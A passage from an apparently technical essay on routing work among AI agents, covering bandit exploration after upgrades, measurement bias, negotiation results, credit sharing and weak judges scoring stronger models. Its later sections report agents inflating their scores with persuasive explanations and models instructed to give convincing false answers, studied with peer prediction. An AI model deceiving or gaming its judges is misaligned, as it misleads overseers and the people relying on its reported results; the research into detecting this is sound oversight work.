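Discounting old outcomes can bring neglected agents back into use. The discounted sampler in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) shrinks the past evidence for every model after each round, even for models it didn't use. If the tutorial's sampler multiplied all its real counts by 0.98 after each network task, the chance of picking the upgraded agent would rise to about 3% after 100 tasks and 10% after 200. The chance of picking weak agents that hadn't improved would also rise, so the network would waste many tasks on them.

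It matters whether old results fade with each task in the network or only with each task the agent itself completes. An agent that receives 1% of tasks waits about 100 network tasks between results. With a factor of 0.98 per network task, the weight of its old results falls to 13% in that time. The router would explore promptly, but it would judge the agent almost entirely on its latest task.

The choice of exploration rule may matter less than having useful results to learn from. *AEL* (2026) used Thompson sampling to choose how an agent retrieves its memories, and the method beat naive alternatives by less than 3 percentage points on training reward. In the agent memory system described in *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026), one component used 629 recorded outcomes to decide which sources to trust, but every outcome was the neutral default of 0.5, so no update rule could have extracted a preference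 from them. Another component had spread 1,405 trials over 165 options, or fewer than nine each on average.

### What the guarantees assume

Any exploration rule must send some tasks to weaker agents to find a new leader. *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs* (2025) proves a lower limit on regret by dividing time into batches in which one model is strong and the others are weak. The strong model can change from batch to batch, so a router has to search for it again in each one. As a rough guide, telling two agents apart takes on the order of 1/ε² results from each, where ε is the difference in their success rates. For the upgraded agent and its rival, ε is 0.15, so 1/ε² is about 44.

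Researchers have also studied "rising bandits", whose options improve. *Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of option. A rested option improves only when somebody uses it, like an agent that learns from its own tasks. A restless option changes with time whether or not anybody uses it, as when an operator replaces an agent's model. Exploring a rested option also improves it.

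The 2022 paper assumes that options never get worse and that each improvement is no larger than the one before it. The second assumption, called concavity, lets a router use an agent's recent progress to set an upper bound on how good the agent could become. A capability jump violates this assumption, because the upgraded agent makes no progress for 200 tasks and then gains 35 points at once. *Bridging Rested and Restless Bandits with Graph-Triggering* (2024) notes that its guarantees would fail without concavity.

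Even steady improvement can be hard to foresee. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) constructs two situations in which an option improves identically at first. In one it then levels off, and in the other it keeps improving and becomes the best choice. A router can't distinguish them until it has used the option often enough for the two to diverge, and those tasks will have been wasted if the option levels off.

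*Thompson Sampling-like Algorithms for Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2025) drops the concavity assumption, so its guarantee allows for jumps. The guarantee is weaker for later jumps because it depends on how many tasks the best option needs before its running average overtakes the others. If the agent in the example improved on its 201st task, that number would be 467.

### What should happen to a new version's record?

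So far the router has had to infer the upgrade from results. If the operator announces the upgrade, the network can handle the old record in different ways. Using plain averages, the table estimates how many tasks the new version would need under three policies. The last column shows the reverse case, an agent that drops from 95% to 60% after an update.

| Policy | Tasks for the improved version to pass the 80% rival | Tasks for the worsened version to fall below it |
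|---|---|---|
| Inherit all 200 results | 267 | 150 |
| Inherit the old average, but count it as 20 results | 27 | 15 |
| Start with two imaginary successes and two failures | 8 | 0 |

If a new version of an agent inherits the old version's full record, the record is slow to reflect either a gain or a loss in capability. The tutorial's software carries the record over by default, because it stores results by agent and task category, not by version. Starting a new record reflects the change fastest, but it throws away useful evidence when the two versions differ little. It also gives the operator of a poor agent a reason to announce a new version just to erase its record.

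Keeping the old average at reduced strength is a reasonable compromise. Taberner-Miller tested routers that started with earlier data about the models, and varied how many results that data counted for. Counting representative data as 1,000 results reduced median regret by 29% compared with starting without data. When the data had the best and worst models swapped, the same setting raised regret by 37%. Counting the data as only 10 results removed nearly all of that harm and still reduced regret by about 17% when the data was right. When a new version of a model overtakes a former leader, the old version's record becomes misleading in much the same way.

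Testing the new version first can resolve most of the uncertainty. Suppose the network gives it 20 ordinary tasks and promotes it if it succeeds on at least 18. A version that is right 95% of the time has a 92% chance of passing, while one still at 60% has a 0.4% chance. If the upgrade did nothing, the test would cause about four more failures than giving those tasks to the rival. An agent that is only as good as the rival would pass about a fifth of the time, but promoting it would do no harm.

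Several routers already work this way. *ICL-Router* (2025) runs each new model on a fixed set of questions and uses the results to predict where it will succeed. In *Federate the Router* (2026), each participant tests new models on 10% of its own prompts, and the router's balance of accuracy and cost improves without full retraining. *Agentic Routing* (2026) applies a similar test to the router itself, putting a new version into service only if it improves results at the same budget or lowers cost at the same quality.

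Published descriptions are a weaker substitute for testing. *Router-R1* (2025) starts with short summaries of each model and uses later results to correct them. *IRT-Router* (2025) was right only 67% of the time when predicting whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that was new to it, would answer questions correctly.

### Measured adaptation times

A router already trained on other models' results can make use of a new model after very few results. Lai and Ye (2026), in *Pretrain Once, Route Anywhere*, trained a router on 1.73 million results from many models and tasks. They then gave it a handful of results from each model in an unfamiliar pool, and it predicted which model would do best on each question. When a new model joined the pool, the router needed eight results from that model to outperform competing routers that had been refitted to include it. It needed 16 before the enlarged pool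 beat the old one.

Eight results on their own are weak evidence of an agent's capability. An agent that is right 80% of the time gets all eight right 17% of the time, and one that is right 95% of the time does so only 66% of the time. Lai and Ye's router gets more out of eight results by comparing their pattern with those of models it encountered in training, though this could work less well for a model whose strengths are unlike those of any earlier model. The router's advantage also shrinks quickly as results accumulate. On a benchmark that included images, its choices scored 73.2% with eight results per model, 2.2 points above the best competitor, and 74.9% with 32 results, a lead of 0.5 points.

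*LatentRouter* (2026) measured a slower gain. It removed one model during training and then put it back with different numbers of test results. Average quality was 0.771 with no results, 0.781 with 16, 0.789 with 64 and 0.793 with 128, compared with 0.801 with all the data. The first 16 results closed a third of the gap, and 128 closed nearly three quarters.

A router can perform well while exploring only a small share of the questions. When Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) enlarged a pool from three models to ten in *AdaptRouter*, accuracy rose from 67.2% to 72.1%. With only 5% of the questions used for exploration, the router came within 1.9 points of what it achieved with exploration budgets of up to 90%.

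In Taberner-Miller's simulation, the router sent 20 requests to a newly added model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, and then used an upper-confidence rule to choose between models. When the new model was good and cheap, the router adopted it for lasting use within about 142 requests in all 80 runs, though its share settled at only 4% to 10%, depending on the budget. When the new model was bad, the router rejected it every time.

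All of these routers had been told that a model was new, but another part of the same simulation comes closer to an unannounced jump. Taberner-Miller lowered the quality of one model, Mistral-Large, from about 0.92 to 0.75 for 608 requests and then restored it without notifying the router. At a moderate budget, the model's share of requests fell from 71% to 50% during the bad period and rose only to 54% over the next 608 requests. Average quality recovered to 97.5% of its original level because other models had taken over much of the work. Exploration alone could not restore Mistral-Large's share quickly, since the penalty for its cost could outweigh the bonus for trying it. The router was still recovering after 608 requests. When it had 1,216 requests after the restoration, it recovered from quality drops of up to about 30%, compared with 17% when it had 608.

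## When do outcomes fail to show how strong an agent is?

A network's record can give a false picture of how strong an agent is even if the network records every result honestly and its judge never makes a mistake. The tasks may be too easy to separate good agents from excellent ones, the router may send some agents harder tasks than others, or the network may count a result other than the one that matters. A judge weaker than the agents would add errors of its own, and so would an agent that deliberately distorted its record.

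### When nearly every task succeeds

Suppose one agent succeeds on 98% of tasks and another on 99.5%. To tell them apart, a network needs roughly this many results from each:

n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and the factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. For these agents, n is about 860 tasks each. Only the failures distinguish them, and in 860 tasks one agent fails about 17 times and the other about 4. If the tasks were harder and two agents succeeded on 20% and 70% of them, about 12 tasks each would be enough.

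Few routers could collect 860 results from an agent before its operator changed it again. If the agent received 1% of tasks for exploration, the network would have to handle 86,000 tasks to produce that many results. Discounting old results makes the problem worse, because with a forgetting factor of 0.98, a score never becomes more precise than a plain average of 99 results.

When two agents rank closely, as these do, a router that confuses them loses few successes, here 1.5 per hundred tasks. The confusion can matter much more when deciding how much authority to give each agent. If a mistaken account deletion costs $5,000, a $50 human check is worth paying for with the first agent but not with the second.

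Public tests of agents often have too few tasks to show which agent is better. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) reanalysed results from seven benchmarks. On each benchmark, they listed the agents whose accuracy no cheaper agent could match, and tested whether each step up in price brought a statistically significant gain in accuracy. For 27 of the 35 steps, the gain was not significant. On 48 software-repair tasks, the leading agent cost $170.78 to run and beat a $34.16 agent by 14.6 percentage points, but this was a difference of only seven tasks and was not significant. With 48 tasks, no gap below 12.5 points could be significant, even if the same agent did better on every task where the two differed. On a set of 307 programming problems, all four steps were significant.

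When outcomes don't show which of two agents is better, the agents may still differ, so the network should test them further or, if the stakes are low, choose the cheaper one. Testing can be fairly cheap. Srinivasan and Menzies tried successive halving, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the worse half, and repeats with the survivors. On the software tasks, this method usually found an affordable agent that was statistically indistinguishable from the best, and the search cost 6.6% as much as testing everything, although this assumed that each task's cost was known beforehand.

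An agent can also score differently each time it takes the same test. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point improvement with 80% probability requires nine runs per agent.

### Ability minus difficulty

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published a model in 1960 that explains why easy tasks are so uninformative. It places an agent's ability θ and a task's difficulty b on the same scale. The probability of success is

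p = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

so the log-odds of success are simply θ − b, ability minus difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. Educational researchers use the model for exams, as in *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026), and *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) treats language models as the students.

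On this scale, the 98% and 99.5% agents are 1.4 units apart. In the table, that gap stays fixed and only task difficulty changes.

| Weaker agent's success rate | Stronger agent's success rate | Results needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 99.5% | 860 |
| 90% | 97.3% | 170 |
| 50% | 80.2% | 35 |
| 20% | 50.4% | 35 |
| 2% | 7.6% | 220 |
| 0.5% | 2.0% | 860 |

Very hard tasks are as uninformative as very easy ones, because nearly every result is a failure. The agents that succeed on 20% and 70% of tasks are 2.2 units apart in ability. This larger gap is part of the reason it takes only 12 results to tell them apart, but most of the reduction comes from the difficulty of the tasks.

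To compare agents, a network should therefore use tasks that they complete about half the time. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) calls these tasks near a model's boundary. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and suggests that scores based on these estimates can keep distinguishing strong models for longer than plain accuracy can. But a router doesn't choose its customers' requests, so if those are mostly easy, it would need to set harder test tasks of its own.

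In the Rasch model, θ − b equals an agent's log-odds weight, so every agent's vote weight should fall by the same amount as questions get harder. The agents that were right 99% and 70% of the time had weights of 4.60 and 0.85. On questions 0.85 units harder, those weights fall to 3.75 and 0, so the weak agents are guessing and the network should ignore them. On questions two units easier, the weights rise to 6.60 and 2.85, and the strong agent's vote counts as much as only 2.3 weak votes instead of 5.4. A network that learned its weights on easy questions would under-weight the strong agent on hard ones.

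The basic model implies that a better agent has a better chance on every task. That is false for Gemma and Qwen, since in Ali's experiments one was stronger on written questions and the other on forensics. The *LSIRM* study adds a term for tasks that suit particular AI models. The basic model also ignores lucky guesses, so it would predict a success rate below 50% on yes-or-no questions so hard that an agent can only guess. More elaborate versions, such as the one in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025), add a guessing term. The version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) adds a term for how strict the grader is.

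### When strong agents get the hard tasks

A sensible router sends hard tasks to strong agents, which makes the strong agents' records look worse. For example, if a network has 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones, and the router sends 90 of the hard ones to its strong agent, the other agents handle only 10 hard tasks between them.

| Agent | Hard tasks | Easy tasks | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
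| Strong | 90 tasks, 60% success | 10 tasks, 99% success | 63.9% |
| Weak | 10 tasks, 20% success | 90 tasks, 90% success | 83.0% |

The strong agent is better at both kinds of task, but the weak one has the higher overall success rate. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A router that ranked agents by overall success would start sending hard tasks to the weak agent, which fails at four in five of them. These failures would eventually lower the weak agent's score, so the router might keep switching hard tasks between the agents without ever reaching the right division of work.

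If the network records which tasks are hard, it can correct the comparison by weighting both agents' results to the same mix of tasks. With hard and easy tasks weighted equally, the strong agent scores 79.5% and the weak one 55%. The correction makes the estimates less precise, because the weak agent's rate on hard tasks comes from only ten results. If the router had never given the weak agent a hard task, the network could correct the comparison only by making an assumption about how the agent would have done.

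The Rasch model can make the same correction when agents have attempted different sets of tasks, as long as the sets overlap enough for the network to estimate difficulty. This works well for exams, where thousands of students answer each question. But most of a router's tasks are new, and only one agent attempts each, so a failure could be due to a hard task or a weak agent. The network must estimate difficulty for categories of task or predict it from the request's wording. Any differences in difficulty that these estimates miss will still affect the agents' scores.

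Random assignment also accounts for unrecorded difficulty. If the router assigns some tasks at random, both agents will receive the same mix of easy and hard tasks on average, and the network can compare their results on only those tasks. In the example, about 54 randomly assigned tasks per agent would be enough to detect the difference. The weak agent would fail about 13 more of its 54 tasks than the strong agent would have failed on the same tasks.

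### Learning from a router's own logs

A router that already makes some of its choices at random can get much the same benefit from its ordinary records, as long as it logs the probability of each choice. The network then counts each result in inverse proportion to that probability. In the example, the weak agent had a 10% chance of receiving any hard task and a 90% chance of receiving any easy one. Each of its hard tasks therefore counts as 10, and each of its easy tasks as about 1.11. Its weighted success rate is

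(2 × 10 + 81 × 1.11) / (10 × 10 + 90 × 1.11) = 55%

which is the same as the rate corrected for difficulty, though the calculation never used the labels "hard" and "easy". But a router that always sends hard tasks to the same agent has no such probabilities to use, because the other agents' chances are zero.

In *Causal LLM Routing*, Tsiourvas, Sun and Perakis (2025) tested corrections of this kind on 44,241 prompts that 13 models had answered. To imitate a router's log, they kept only one model's result for each prompt. They then trained routers on the remaining results, mainly with a "doubly robust" method. This method combines inverse weighting with a prediction of how each model would have done, and it is accurate if either part is right. When cost didn't matter, a router trained without any correction scored 66.9, while the corrected ones scored between 83.3 and 85.0. A router trained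 on every model's results scored 86.0, so the corrections recovered most of what the missing results would have added.

These logs were artificial in that a model that would answer a prompt correctly was up to 2.7 times as likely to be the one kept as a model that would get it wrong, and no real router has that information in advance. Correction didn't always help, since one of the corrected routers did worse than the uncorrected one when cost was given more weight.

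Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Which LLM for Which Work?*, corrected logs by re-running random samples of requests on chosen models. With accurate scoring, this reduced the quality a company would lose by trusting the raw log by 32%. Methods that used only the log did equally well when they had the true probability of each assignment, but none of the datasets in the study recorded those probabilities. Storing the probability with each decision seems a simple precaution for any router that explores, since it adds only one number. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) warns that which users made the requests can also distort logs, so a random sample should cover the users too.

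### Whose outcome counts?

Random assignment can't help if the network counts the wrong outcome. Khosravi and Huo examined a log of video recommendations, not language-model work, in which clicks served as the recorded score and "likes" as the result the operator valued. Choosing by the raw log produced 1.76 fewer likes per thousand recommendations than the best choices. Perfectly removing the bias in assignment increased the shortfall to 2.01. The old assignments and the click score had favoured different options, so their biases had partly cancelled out. The increase was less than two standard errors, so it may be due to chance, but there was no sign that the correction helped.

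Even when user satisfaction is the right outcome to measure, the users who report it may not be typical. According to *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026), one deployed language model appeared to satisfy 34% of users, but the estimate was 83% after accounting for who leaves feedback. For the gap to be that large, dissatisfied users would have to be between nine and ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave feedback. If this ratio were the same for every agent, it would lower all their scores without changing their ranking. But an agent whose users complain more readily than other agents' users would receive too little work.

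An agent can also complete a task for the person who requested it but cause damage elsewhere. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 achieved their goals on 87.6% and 88.1% of 201 tasks, but their scores were 16.4 points apart on a measure that accounted for side effects. A router that recorded only whether the agent achieved the goal would have given them nearly equal ratings.

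### Project Deal

The choice of outcome is especially important in negotiation, because one side's gain can be the other's loss. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market that the AI company ran for its San Francisco employees in December 2025. Each of 69 volunteers had $100 to spend and some belongings to sell. The company's model, Claude, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade and at what prices. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the messaging service Slack, and the employees could not intervene.

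Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, rather than Opus. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and employees later exchanged the goods in person. The employees didn't know which market was real, or that the models differed, until they had completed a survey about all four.

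Participants completed 2.07 more deals on average with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. One seller's agent sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Opus was also 6.6 percentage points more likely to sell a given item, though that difference wasn't statistically significant. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on sales or prices once the researchers allowed for higher asking prices.

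The participants' ratings showed almost none of this. On a scale from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Satisfaction with deals was 0.2 points higher with Opus, which could easily be chance. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. With so few people, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey doesn't rule out a preference for Opus. But a router relying on a few dozen ratings would have missed a difference that was plain in the prices.

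Scoring agents by profit would have detected the difference, but it might have rewarded the wrong thing. Suppose a seller would accept $10 for a lamp and a buyer would pay up to $30. Any price in between leaves them a combined $20 better off, and the price only affects how they split that gain. A router working for the seller should prefer an agent that gets $25 to one that gets $20. If the router serves everyone in the market, the extra $5 is no reason to give that agent more work. Opus's additional deals are better evidence of value to the whole market, as long as both sides wanted them.

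Profit also depends on the opponent's ability. When Opus represents both sides, its $2.68 advantage as a seller and its $2.45 advantage as a buyer nearly cancel. An Opus agent's profits would fall if the people it traded with switched from Haiku to Opus, even though its own ability hadn't changed. A network could adjust for this as chess ratings do, by replacing the task's difficulty in the Rasch formula with the opponent's ability.

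The experiment was small, the participants were all volunteers from one company, the sums were low, and both models were versions of Claude. The price estimates come from completed deals, so they may be too high if Opus agents were also better at finding good opportunities. Companies with more at stake might check the prices their agents obtained more carefully than these participants did.

### Simulated negotiations

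Simulations support the finding that stronger agents get better prices, but weaker agents lost more as sellers than as buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had older models bargain over cars, electronics and homes. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less, while weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more. The average payment was about $1.4 million, so the homes probably account for most of these differences. In Project Deal, the effects on buyers and sellers were similar in size.

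Counting completed deals can rank negotiators badly. In the same study, GPT-3.5 and the smaller Qwen2.5 models closed more deals than most stronger models, but at thin margins. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 13 models face identical simulated opponents 1,800 times each and found a clear ceiling effect. When a deal was possible, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro had the highest deal rate, 99.9%, but captured only 52% of the available gains, while Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3% and captured 69%. Measuring the gains revealed a difference between the models that was hardly visible in their deal rates.

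However, a large share of the gains doesn't always show that an agent is capable. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Capability did increase the total value the two sides created, from 91.0% of the possible total for the weakest tier to 98.9% for the strongest, before counting the cost of delay. The weakest models also accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest never did.

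Who received that value depended more on which company had built the model. Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to strong models from the other two companies. Among OpenAI's models, the more capable one did get the larger share. The same happened in Project Deal, where both models also came from one company. The biggest influence on the split was how patient the operator told each agent to be. Profits would therefore partly reflect the operator's instructions, and a network that cared about total value would give a capable agent like Qwen too little weight if it weighted agents by profit.

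### Dividing credit for joint work

When agents work as a team, the network sees only one result and has to divide the credit among the members. Suppose agents A, B and C work on software jobs. A writes good code, while B and C mainly help by catching A's mistakes, and both catch the same ones. A succeeds on 60% of jobs alone. B and C succeed on 20%, whether they work separately or together. A succeeds on 90% when working with B, C or both.

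If the network records the team's result for each member, all three will have a 90% success rate, and the router may assign B to jobs alone. The network could instead credit each agent with how much the team's success rate would fall without it. That gives A 70 points but B and C nothing, because either can replace the other, even though losing both would lower the rate by 30 points.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this problem. Each agent's credit is the average amount it adds when the agents join the team one at a time, taken over every possible order, of which there are six here. A adds 60 points in the two orders where it comes first and 70 in the other four, an average of 66.7. B adds 20 points in the two orders where it comes first, 30 when it joins straight after A and before C, and nothing in the other three, an average of 11.7. C's credit is the same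 as B's.

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team result on every record | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Loss if the agent left | 70 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 66.7 | 11.7 | 11.7 |

The Shapley values add up to the team's 90 points, and agents that contribute equally get equal credit. But calculating them requires the success rate of every possible team, including teams that the router has never formed. Three agents can form seven teams, and ten agents can form 1,023. Averaging over a random sample of joining orders reduces the work, but the network still needs enough results from each team in the sample. Assigning agents to teams at random would provide some of those results and prevent an agent from looking strong just because it always works with A.

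A fair division of credit may not show which agent to assign next. Adding C to a job that already has A and B would not raise the chance of success, whatever C's Shapley value, but adding C to A's job when B is busy would raise it by 30 percentage points. The router should therefore choose team members by how much they would add to the agents already on the job, and use the Shapley value for questions such as how to share a payment.

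## Can weaker agents score a stronger one?

The network must determine whether a job succeeded before it can divide the credit. Tests can check a program automatically, but a legal argument or a research plan has no automatic check, so a judge has to decide whether it succeeded. Once one agent becomes much more capable than the rest of the network, that judge will often be a weaker model than the agent it is judging.

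### How a weaker judge goes wrong

A judge can reject correct work or accept incorrect work. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, measured both errors by having 15 models judge one another's solutions to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers checked the verdicts against the right answers, which the judges did not have. On harder problems the judges rejected more correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. The judges also caught fewer of the errors made by stronger models. A strong agent that receives the hard tasks will therefore lose credit for some of its correct work, and more of its mistakes will pass as successes.

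As a judge, GPT-4o helped little more than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B when strong models wrote the answers, or when the problems were very easy or very hard. Judges helped with weaker models' answers, where errors are easier to spot. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the answers that GPT-4o accepted, the gap in accuracy between Gemma2-9B and the larger Gemma2-27B shrank by 76%. A router that checks answers before using them may therefore be right to give a cheap, weak agent more work than its unchecked accuracy would justify.

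Good presentation can also mislead judges. All 14 models tested in *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) were susceptible to persuasive wording and often inflated the scores of incorrect mathematical solutions. An agent can mislead judges without trying to persuade them. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), adding an ordinary, plausible explanation to a wrong answer made 14 judges 12.7 percentage points less likely to reject it, about the same as adding a deliberately persuasive one (12.5 points). The rejection rate of open-source judges fell by about 20 points on average, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they came with explanations. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found that models, especially small ones, tend to approve answers when in doubt.

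The table shows how these errors could reverse a ranking. The acceptance rates are invented.

| Agent | Truly right | Judge accepts its correct work | Judge accepts its wrong work | Recorded success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent on ordinary tasks | 80% | 90% | 20% | 76% |
| Strong agent on hard tasks | 95% | 70% | 60% | 69.5% |
| Weak but persuasive agent | 60% | 90% | 70% | 82% |

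The best agent comes last and the worst comes first. A router that trusted this record would under-weight one and over-weight the other.

Checking work is often easier than doing it, so a weaker agent may be able to score a stronger one. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had models check their own solutions to very hard mathematics problems, step by step. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps accurately than they had written correctly. However, a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows only that the models did better than that low standard.

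### Correcting for a judge's errors

A network that knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds both rates into its estimates of accuracy. In the simplest version of this idea, if the judge accepts a share t of correct work and a share f of wrong work, an agent with a recorded success rate r has a true rate of

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

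For the strong agent this gives (0.695 − 0.60) / (0.70 − 0.60) = 95%, the correct value. But the judge can hardly tell this agent's correct work from its mistakes, so small errors change the estimate a lot. If the network used 72% for t instead of 70%, it would estimate the agent's accuracy at only 79%.

The network also needs separate error rates for each agent and level of difficulty. If it applied the ordinary agent's rates to all three, it would estimate their accuracies at 80%, 71% and 89%, and the ranking would be as wrong as before. Measuring the rates requires tasks with known answers. Li's correction for weak judges, for example, needed the answers to half the questions in each dataset. Answer keys are hardest to obtain for tasks on which a strong agent outperforms its judges.

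### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction is meant to work without an answer key. It scores an agent's answer by how much the answer helps predict other agents' answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted the method to language models.

In slides about the work, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea with a puzzle. A circle of radius 1 rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. How many times does it turn? The answer is 4, because travelling around the larger circle adds one turn to the 3 you would expect from the ratio of the radii. Someone who knows this can guess that others will say 3, but those who say 3 have no reason to expect anyone to say 4. If Alice can predict Bob's answer but Bob can't predict hers, Alice probably knows more.

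This simple test is easy to cheat, since an agent could predict others honestly and answer the puzzle at random. Qiu and colleagues therefore ask agents only for their answers and leave the predictions to a third party. Each comparison has three roles. The source is the agent being scored, the target is another agent that answered the same question, and the expert is a model that predicts the target's answer. Despite its name, the expert can be much weaker than both. The source's score is

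log Pr(target's answer given source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

To obtain these probabilities, the researchers show the expert three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, then the new question with the source's answer. They calculate how likely the expert would be to write exactly what the target wrote, then repeat the calculation without the source's answers. Each agent serves as both source and target, and its score is its average as a source.

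In the earlier group of eleven agents, one is right 99% of the time and ten are right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. The strong agent, as the source, agrees with a weak agent, as the target, on 69.6% of questions. Without the strong agent's answer, the expert gives the target's answer a probability of 0.5. With it, the expert gives 0.696 to the same answer and 0.304 to the opposite one. The strong agent therefore scores log(0.696/0.5) = 0.331 when the two agree and log(0.304/0.5) = −0.498 when they don't, an average of 0.079. Two weak agents agree 58% of the time, so a weak agent scores an average of 0.013 for predicting another.

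### What the theorem guarantees

Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain by being the only one to change its strategy. No other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected score. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share a prior, a set of beliefs about how the agents' answers will be related. When an expert has the right prior, the average score equals the mutual information between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. Distorting an answer can't increase the mutual information. If the strong agent answered at random half the time, its average score would fall from 0.079 to 0.019.

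But there are other equilibria, such as every agent always answering yes. Every answer is then perfectly predictable, so all scores are zero, and an agent that switches to honest answers gains nothing. Waggoner and Chen proved in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* (2013) that almost all methods of this general kind have equilibria that reveal nothing. They also proved that without assumptions about what the participants know, no method can give them a strict incentive to be truthful.

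Rewarding agents simply for agreeing requires no such assumptions, but Waggoner and Chen show that it elicits only what the participants know in common. In the ESP Game, two players see the same image and score points when they type the same word. A player who recognises a rare species of bird is more likely to score by typing "bird" than by naming the species. A strong agent would have a similar incentive to withhold what the weaker agents don't know.

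Different models are unlikely to share exactly the same prior. A second theorem by Qiu and colleagues allows priors to differ if they come from the same population and the groups of participants and experts are large enough. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, in that an agent can gain at most a small amount ε by lying. It is enough for each group to have at least

(16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

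members, where I limits how strongly answers can be related, L limits how far priors can differ, A is the number of possible answers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With I + L = 2, ε = 0.1, four possible answers and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Smaller groups may work in practice, but the theorem gives a network of ten agents no assurance.

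### Results on models from 0.135B to 405B parameters

Peer prediction worked better in several experiments than theory alone suggests. Qiu and colleagues used 37,079 questions from 85 subjects and used the answer keys only to check the results. Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters answered the questions, and the larger models tended to receive higher scores, even though the expert, Mistral-7B, was smaller than all three.

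The method also detected deception by much larger models. The researchers told some copies of a model to answer honestly and others to give convincing false answers, then tested how well scores identified the honest copies. Models used as ordinary judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were over 100 times the expert's size. According to Qiu and colleagues, a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a false answer damages its prediction more.

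This pattern was less regular for individual pairs of models. When honest and deceptive copies of Qwen2.5-7B competed, an expert with 0.5 billion parameters scored the honest copy higher on 80% of questions. The figure was 44% for a 3-billion-parameter expert, which is worse than chance, and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter one. A wider gap may help on average, but each expert would need to be tested before a network used it.

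Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, using an expert with only 0.135 billion parameters. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, and it recovered more than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter judge.

Routing mostly depends on whether answers are correct, however, and detecting mistakes is different from detecting dishonesty. When the participants had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, scores from the best peer-prediction expert (0.5 billion) had a correlation of 0.19 with correctness. No judge with up to 3 billion parameters did as well, but a 7-billion-parameter judge reached 0.24. As a peer-prediction expert, the 7-billion-parameter model had a correlation of −0.16, so correct answers tended to receive lower scores. Comparing a continuous score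 with a yes-or-no result keeps all these correlations low, but it doesn't explain a negative one.

Results also depended on the subject. The correlation between average score and average accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Automatic checks are also scarce in the humanities, so the method seems weakest in some of the subjects where it is most needed.

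Qiu and colleagues presented the study at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. No independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared yet. The experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear how well the method would work with today's strongest agents.

### One strong agent among many weak ones

Peer prediction is difficult in a network where one agent has just pulled ahead, because the weak agents may make the same mistakes and so predict one another very well. The table gives average scores for the group of eleven, assuming a perfect expert. The middle row uses the average correlation of 0.55 that Turkmen and colleagues estimated on medical questions.

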